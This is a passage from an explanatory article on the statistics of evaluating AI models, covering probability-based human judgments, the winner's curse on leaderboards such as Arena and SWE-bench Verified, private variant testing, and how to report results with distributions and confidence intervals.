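2. After reading all of them, the judge estimates, from 0 to 100, the percentage chance that system X is better than system Y.
3. The evaluator can also ask for the chance that Y is better than X, and exclude anyone whose two estimates add up to more than 110.
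4. The evaluator averages the estimates and tests whether the result differs significantly from 50%.

This lets judges express uncertainty that a vote doesn't record. In the last example, suppose judges who saw a failure give the erratic model a 5% chance of being better. The average estimate will correctly favor the steady model as long as the judges who saw five good answers put the erratic model's chance below about 81%. Those judges would have to remember that five good answers don't rule out an occasional failure.

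Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested the method in 2022 on four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 (Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, from smallest to largest). Each judge read 25 stories, one by each model and one by a human for each of five prompts. The judges knew that some writers were human and some were AI, but not which. They estimated the probabilities and then rated one story by each writer from 1 to 5. The results cover 90 judges.

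The researchers expected each model to beat the next smaller one. They also expected the human to beat Ada and to tie with Davinci, because earlier work had found that people couldn't tell Davinci's writing from a human's.

| Comparison | Expected result | Average probability that the first is better | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage and Ada | Babbage better | 68.8%* | +0.64* |
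| Curie and Babbage | Curie better | 63.0%* | +0.32 |
| Davinci and Curie | Davinci better | 57.5%* | +0.24 |
| Ada and human | Human better | 42.0%* | −0.82* |
| Human and Davinci | No difference | 54.4% | −0.39* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The probabilities matched all five expectations and the ratings matched only two, so the new method looks decisively better.

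The researchers counted results as significant at the 10% level. At the more common 5% level, the score would have been closer, at four to three, because the probabilities would not have shown the human's advantage over Ada and the ratings would have correctly shown no difference between the human and Davinci.

The judges also estimated the probabilities after reading five stories by each writer, but rated only the first of the five. Some of the advantage may have come from the extra evidence, so ratings of all 25 stories might have done better. The expected results are uncertain too. People may enjoy one of two stories more even if they can't tell which one a human wrote. The researchers also shortened the human stories to match the longest AI story for each prompt, which may have cut off some endings.

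The percentages are hard to interpret as measures of how much better a system is. On average, judges gave Babbage a 69% chance of being better than Ada but gave the human only a 58% chance, even though their other estimates put the human about level with Davinci, which was two sizes above Babbage. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their method doesn't measure the size of a preference. The same average can also describe very different groups of judges. An average of 60% could mean that every judge leans slightly toward X, or that 60% of them are certain X is better and 40% are certain it is worse. An evaluator should therefore report how the individual estimates are distributed.

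A second experiment tested how the number of examples affects the estimates. The image generator DALL-E produced pictures either from normal prompts or from prompts with the words shuffled, so that "ball on a chair" might become "chair on a ball". Judges compared the two versions after seeing one, two, four or eight images from each. Their confidence generally rose with the number of images, but they were surprisingly confident after seeing only one from each. The researchers suspect that these judges didn't imagine how much the images could vary, and recommend showing at least four examples. Only 29 of the 60 people recruited remained after exclusions. Some were excluded because their two probabilities added up to more than 110%, which suggests that many people may find this kind of question confusing.

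### Whether judges should combine the answers themselves

Choosing between sets and estimating a probability both require judges to combine many answers in their heads. When people do this, they neglect sample size, overlook differences in spread, and give too much weight to whatever they notice most. *The influence of attention on value integration* describes experiments in which people combined a series of numbers. They gave more weight to recent numbers, and to either the highest or the lowest ones, depending on how the researchers framed the task. A judge who reads ten answers could similarly be influenced by which one came last, or by whether they are asked to choose a model or reject one.

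Research on hiring and medicine suggests that people should use a formula to combine information into a judgment. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed studies of human health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than people on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) found that even experts lost accuracy when they combined information about applicants in their heads. Using a formula improved predictions of job performance by more than 50%, according to the abstract reprinted by Decision Science News.

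These findings are about how people combine information, not how they collect it. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* gives the example of interview scores, which can be subjective and still go into a formula with test scores. An AI evaluation could work the same way, with judges scoring each answer and the evaluator calculating the result. If the 100 judges in the earlier example had scored their answers accurately instead of choosing a set, the evaluator would have had 500 scores for each model. The average scores would have put the steady model ahead about 99% of the time.

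Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reply that there is "no canonical way" to turn preferences between answers into a preference between systems. One judge may prefer the system that wins more than half the comparisons, while another may prefer the one whose worst answer is less bad. An evaluator who averages the scores has chosen a rule that some judges would reject. The hiring research can't settle this, because an employer can later check how well someone does the job, but no comparable check can prove that a preference was wrong.

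The choice of rule depends on what people value, but a judge can choose a rule without applying it from memory. From the same scores, an evaluator can calculate the average, the win rate and the share of unacceptable answers, and readers can use whichever matters to them. To learn the judges' own overall preference, the evaluator can have them score the answers, then show them all the scores for each model and ask which model they would choose.

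Scoring each answer separately misses qualities that appear only across several answers. *Beyond One Output* gives the example of a model that kept naming its characters Elara when asked to invent historical figures. Each biography might deserve a good score, but a novelist who wanted ten different characters would be disappointed. Contradictions between answers are also easy to miss this way, and a judge has to see the answers together to notice either problem.

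### Matching the format to the target

| What the evaluator wants to know | Suitable format | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Which model's answer people usually prefer | Single pair | Don't treat the win rate as a measure of average quality |
| Which model is better on average | Individual scores, with about three models' answers per screen | Use a fine scale with a description of each level |
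| How often a model fails | Acceptable or unacceptable, one answer at a time | Collect hundreds of answers and use judges who can recognize the failures |
| How good the best of several drafts is | Individual scores for repeated answers to each prompt | Check whether users can pick out the best draft |
| Whether a model's answers are varied or contradictory | Sets | Show the same number from each model and keep the texts short |
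| Which model people would choose overall | Probability | Show at least four answers from each and report how judges' estimates differ |

Evaluators can also combine formats. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected both five-point ratings and pairwise preferences for answers to open-ended questions. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, did the same with 150 Chinese paintings and worked out how to merge the two. Fifteen experts, five for each type of painting, judged the paintings in both ways. Their agreement about the ranking was 0.80 with pairwise choices and 0.70 with ratings, where 1 is complete agreement. But the choices alone couldn't show whether the top painting was excellent or merely the best of a mediocre group. Zhao and colleagues therefore ordered the paintings using the choices, and placed that order on the five-point scale using paintings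 whose ratings the experts agreed on.

The same method could measure how much a model's answers vary in quality if evaluators compared individual answers, including answers from the same model, and gave each answer its own score. The number of comparisons needed would limit this to small tests. For each type of painting, every expert compared 612 pairs on each of five qualities, such as composition and color, to place just 50 paintings on the scale.

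## Naming a winner and reporting the result

Whichever format the judges use, the evaluator ends up with a score for each model and usually names the highest-scoring model the winner. That model may well be the best, but its score will tend to be too high because luck probably helped it finish first.

### The winner's curse

Suppose 20 models are equally good, with a true average of 60, and an evaluator measures each one with a standard error of 2 points. Each score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the top score is the one with the largest upward error, which averages about 3.7 points. The evaluator would report about 63.7 for the winner and 56.3 for the model in last place.

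If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the size of the winner's curse among equal models depends only on the standard error and the number of models.

| Models | Average error of the top score, in standard errors | With a standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 points |

Halving the error takes four times as many answers. The problem is smaller when the models differ a lot, because a mediocre model is then very unlikely to finish first by luck.

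Models with less precise scores land at the top or bottom of a ranking more often. Suppose ten of the 20 equal models have a standard error of 2 points, and the other ten have a quarter as many answers and a standard error of 4. One of the models with fewer answers will get the top score nearly nine times in ten, and one will get the bottom score just as often. New models on a public leaderboard have the fewest votes, so their early scores are the most likely to be extreme. Models with erratic answers are also more likely to get extreme scores, even when every model gives the same number of answers. With 25 answers, a spread of 15 points gives a standard error of 3, while a spread of 5 gives a standard error of 1.

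### How often the leader is uncertain

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the winner's curse on 14 AI tests of programming, customer service, following instructions and the quality of written answers. ("SOTA" means state of the art, the best result so far.) Its main example is a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks that 173 AI systems had attempted.

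The researchers used a bootstrap, which estimates the effect of chance by resampling the existing data. They drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked the systems on that sample. They then subtracted the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the sample. After 5,000 rounds, they averaged these differences and multiplied the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a sample of 268 tasks is noisier than the full test. They used fewer than 500 tasks per round because with full-sized resamples they would have counted many chance gaps between nearly equal systems as real.

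Two systems tied for first place at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both scores to 78.3%. Each came first in only about 30% of the samples, while the third-place system came first in 26%. The leading group included 13 systems because their plausible ranks overlapped. The record on this test rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

A score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the correction is only half a standard error, much less than in the example of 20 equal models. This is probably partly because AI systems tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so much of the chance error in their scores is shared. Also, only a few systems are close enough to the top to win by chance.

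Across the 14 tests, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of them. The largest correction was for an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks. On 12 of the 14 tests, more than one model was in the leading group. A more cautious evaluator will get a larger group. On SWE-bench Verified, it grows from 13 systems to 24 if the ranges of plausible ranks must cover 95% of the samples instead of 80%.

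To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose winners on half of each test's tasks and measured them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation with known true scores, it cut the average overestimate from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error only from 1.97 to 1.55. A correction can remove winners' average overestimate, but it can't adjust for how lucky a particular winner was.

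These figures account only for the choice of tasks, with the recorded answers and grades held fixed. New answers or different judges would add uncertainty. Human evaluations that use only a few hundred prompts could easily have a larger winner's curse than most of these tests.

### Testing many variants in private

A developer can add to the winner's curse by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that this was possible on Arena. By their count, Meta had 27 private variants there from January to March 2025, when it was about to release its Llama 4 models. Google had ten, and the researchers found none from academic labs.

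The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model to the leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several variants, capacity permitting. It also pointed out, correctly, that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. Each score had a margin of about 21 points, so the scores of two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer who can publish the higher score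 still benefits from that noise.

The two sides also disagreed about how much a developer gains from testing several variants. In one part of their paper, Singh and colleagues estimated from simulations that testing ten variants adds about 100 points. In another, they estimated that testing 20 adds about 50. LMArena replied that these numbers came from an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would disappear as new votes arrived.

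The operators' figure is plausible. If there are no ties, a score based on 3,000 votes against equal opponents has a standard error of about 6 Elo points, so the highest score among 50 identical variants would be about 14 points too high on average. With 27 variants and 1,000 votes each, it would be about 22 points too high.

When variants differ in quality, however, part of the gain is real. Suppose ten variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the leaderboard measures each with a standard error of 10. On average, the highest measured score will be about 22 points above the variants' true average. About half of that lead is luck, and the other half reflects a better model, at least by the standards of Arena's voters.

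Similar variants also offer fewer chances to get lucky than the same number of independent ones, because they tend to get the same questions right. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants could need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. They also checked 394 pairs of neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses automatically graded tests. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant even before correcting for hidden variants.

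Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard publish every variant's score permanently and limit how many a developer can test at once, for example to three. The operators instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, they would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied the rule to any model tested before release, regardless of the number of variants, but required only "enough fresh votes". Developers can still test several variants and receive the results privately. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

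New votes remove the error only gradually if the old ones still count. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes will reduce the error to about 5.5 points, still more than the gap between the top two models in November 2026. Dropping the earlier votes would remove the error immediately. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) similarly argues that developers gain nothing from lucky private results if the public ranking uses only votes collected after release. Arena's policy doesn't specify whether the earlier votes still count.

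### When the best entrant rarely wins

In a large contest, the best entrant can be less likely to win than a mediocre one. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) shows this by simulating a contest in which forecasters estimate the probabilities of 100 events. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance gets 0.3² = 0.09 points if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, and the lowest total wins. Each forecaster has a fixed typical error. One with an error of 10 percentage points, for example, answers either 25% or 45% when the true probability is 35%.

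In contests between two forecasters, the more accurate one usually won. A forecaster who always gave the true probability won 87% of contests against one with an error of 10 points. Aldous then had 300 forecasters compete together, with errors ranging evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won.

The best forecasters all give almost the same probabilities, so they get almost the same score. The others err in different directions, and a few happen to err toward what actually occurs. Aldous illustrates this with 100 events that each have a 50% chance, using a score where lower is better. A perfect forecaster always scores 25. One who randomly answers 40% or 60% averages 26 but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Against 100 such rivals, the perfect forecaster would almost certainly lose to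 at least one.

Asking more questions makes the best forecaster more likely to win, but a large field requires a great many questions. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) finds that a forecaster who is off by 10 points has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. Even if each of 100 independent rivals has only a 2% chance, at least one of them would beat the perfect forecaster 87% of the time.

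The paradox depends on some forecasters being nearly perfect. When Aldous changed the range of errors to between 15 and 45 points, better forecasters were again more likely to win, though less reliably than one might expect. The paradox also requires many entrants, too few questions to average out luck, and mostly independent errors. Aldous doubts that real forecasters' errors are that independent, since people working from the same evidence tend to err in the same direction.

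A ranking of AI models is usually more like a sports league than a forecasting contest, because mistakes rarely improve a model's answer. In a forecasting contest, someone who wrongly gives a coin flip a 60% chance of heads benefits whenever it lands heads. Something like the paradox can still occur among AI models when the best model is also the most consistent. Suppose the consistent model from earlier, with an average of 65 and a spread of 5, competes against 19 models that each have an average of 60 and a spread of 15.

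| Answers from each model | Chance that the best model beats a given rival | Chance that it finishes first | Chance that a given rival finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 25 | 94% | 40% | 3% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 99% | Less than 0.1% |

When each model gives one answer, the highest score among the 19 rivals averages about 88. The consistent model almost never scores that high, so it is less likely than any rival to finish first. When each model gives 25 answers, the consistent model is the most likely winner, but at least one rival still beats it more than half the time.

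### The remedies and their costs

The easiest precaution is to write down the measure that will decide the winner, the prompts and the number of answers before collecting any answers. Otherwise, an evaluator who calculates a win rate, a mean, a failure rate and a best-of-five score can pick whichever favors a preferred model. If two models are equal on four independent measures, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 19% chance of at least one "significant" difference. Deciding in advance reduces flexibility, but an evaluator who later thinks of a better measure can still report it and should say that it was added later.

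Choosing the winner on one set of answers and measuring it on another removes the winner's curse, because the luck that put the model first doesn't carry over to the new answers. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of statistical methods for this problem, notes that splitting the data works even if the choice was informal. But the data used for choosing adds nothing to the final estimate.

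Splitting a fixed set of answers also makes the choice less reliable. Suppose one of two models is 2 points better, and each model's score has a standard error of 2 points on the full set. The evaluator would choose the better model 76% of the time with all the answers but only 69% with half of them. Collecting new answers avoids this loss. In a test of 20 models, retesting only the winner with the same number of answers adds 5% to the cost. The new answers should be to new prompts, because a model that happened to get favorable prompts would benefit from them again.

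The same approach can correct for trying several instructions with each model and reporting the best result. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fixes the list of candidate instructions, then repeatedly splits a separate set of questions in two. It uses one part to set each candidate's weight and the other to compute the scores. The researchers tested the method with 11 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. In some cases it changed the conclusion about whether the tuned instructions were better than the default ones.

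An evaluator who can't get new answers can shrink the scores toward the average, using the formula given earlier. This requires an estimate of how much the models truly differ, and a poor estimate will produce poor corrections.

The right correction also depends on its purpose. Suppose the best model has a true score of 70, but the evaluator picks one with a true score of 68 that scored 73 in the test. The 73 is 5 points too high for the chosen model and 3 points too high for the best one. Correcting it would give a better estimate of the chosen model's quality, but that model would still be 2 points worse than the best one.

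*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared ways to correct the scores when a company tests several versions of something and adopts the best. No correction was best for every purpose. In simulations, uncorrected scores worked best for choosing a winner. Uncorrected scores also gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value when the versions differed a lot, while corrections helped when the versions were similar. Corrections can make the estimate more variable, so the company might be unable to tell whether the winner is better than what it already uses.

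Reporting ties costs nothing to calculate, but it may leave the evaluator without a single winner to announce. In November 2025, Arena began publishing a range of possible ranks beside each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose margins of error lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limits are above its lower limit. If three models score 70, 67 and 60, each with a margin of 4 points, their ranges are

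- 1 to 2 for the model that scored 70
- 1 to 3 for the model that scored 67
- 2 to 3 for the model that scored 60

Arena cautiously treats two models as tied if their ranges of possible ranks overlap. It would call the models at 70 and 60 tied because both could be second, even though their margins of error don't overlap. Someone choosing between two models would learn more from a direct test of the difference between them.

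### An update after a bad week

The same kind of luck can make a useless update look effective. Suppose a company scores 25 answers from its customer service model every week. The answers average 60 with a standard deviation of 15, so the weekly average has a standard error of 3 points. Whenever that average falls below 55, the team rewrites the model's instructions.

Even if the model never changes, this will happen two or three times a year. If the new instructions do nothing, the score will still rise the following week 98% of the time, from an average of 53.8 to an average of 60. The team will probably credit its rewrites, much as the flight instructors credited criticism.

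Waiting for a second bad week before acting would reduce false alarms but delay the response to a real problem. To test the rewrite, the team can randomly assign customers to the old or new instructions over the same period. Some customers would then keep the old instructions for longer, which may be unacceptable if the failures are serious. In that case, the team can rerun recent requests offline with both versions.

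### What readers infer from averages

Readers can misunderstand even an accurate result if the report shows only the averages and their margins of error. In the earlier example, two models average 62 and 60, both with a spread of 15. If the evaluator scores 10,000 answers from each, the margins of error are 0.3 points. The difference then looks decisive on a bar chart, although the better model wins only 54% of comparisons.

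In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023) tested whether experts make this mistake. They ran three preregistered experiments, with plans recorded in advance, on medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. The researchers showed everyone the same scientific findings but randomly assigned participants to graphs that showed the uncertainty of the average, the variation among individual outcomes, or both.

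Experts who saw only the uncertainty of the average could significantly overestimate the effects of treatments. Those who also saw how much individual outcomes varied judged the results more accurately, and on average their other impressions of the findings stayed about the same. The experiments didn't involve AI models, but a leaderboard that shows only scores and margins of error could lead readers to make the same mistake.

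Readers may overlook variation in quality if a table reports it only as a standard deviation. In *Differences of Opinions* (2026), people chose between two options after seeing customer-style ratings in a randomly assigned display. Variation in the ratings affected their choices when they saw it in a graph, but not when they saw it as numbers. Histograms, which show how many ratings fall at each level, had the strongest effect, and people's preferences were much stronger when the ratings varied little. Statistical training made no difference, so expert readers probably need a graph too.

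### A specimen report

Suppose the steady and erratic models each answer the same 1,000 prompts once, judges score the answers accurately, and the sample matches the models' true rates. An evaluator could then report the result as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

> The steady model's average score is 2.0 points higher than the erratic model's (0.7 to 3.3). The erratic model gives the better answer nine times in ten, but one in ten of its answers is worthless.

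| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, chosen in advance to decide the winner | 65.0 | 63.0 (61.7 to 64.3) |
| Win rate | 10% (8% to 12%) | 90% (88% to 92%) |
| Failures, defined in advance as scores below 50 | 0 of 1,000 (at most 0.3%) | 100 of 1,000 (8% to 12%) |
| Versions tested, including unpublished ones | 1 | 1 |

The plot groups the individual answers by score, and each dot represents 50 answers.

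| Score | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| 70–79 | | ●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●● |
| 60–69 | ●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●● | |
| 50–59 | | |
| 40–49 | | |
| 30–39 | | |
| 20–29 | | |
| 10–19 | | |
| 0–9 | | ●● |

The steady model wins because it has the higher mean, the measure the evaluator chose in advance, but readers who can easily spot and discard failures may prefer the erratic one. The plot shows that none of the erratic model's answers scored near its mean of 63, which keeps the mean from being mistaken for a typical score.

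With only 200 prompts and the same rates, the evaluator would have to report the means as tied, because the interval for the difference would run from −0.9 to 4.9 points. The difference in failures would still be clear, at 20 of 200 compared with none. In either case, the evaluator should publish the failed answers with their prompts so readers can check whether the failures cluster in the kind of work they need done.
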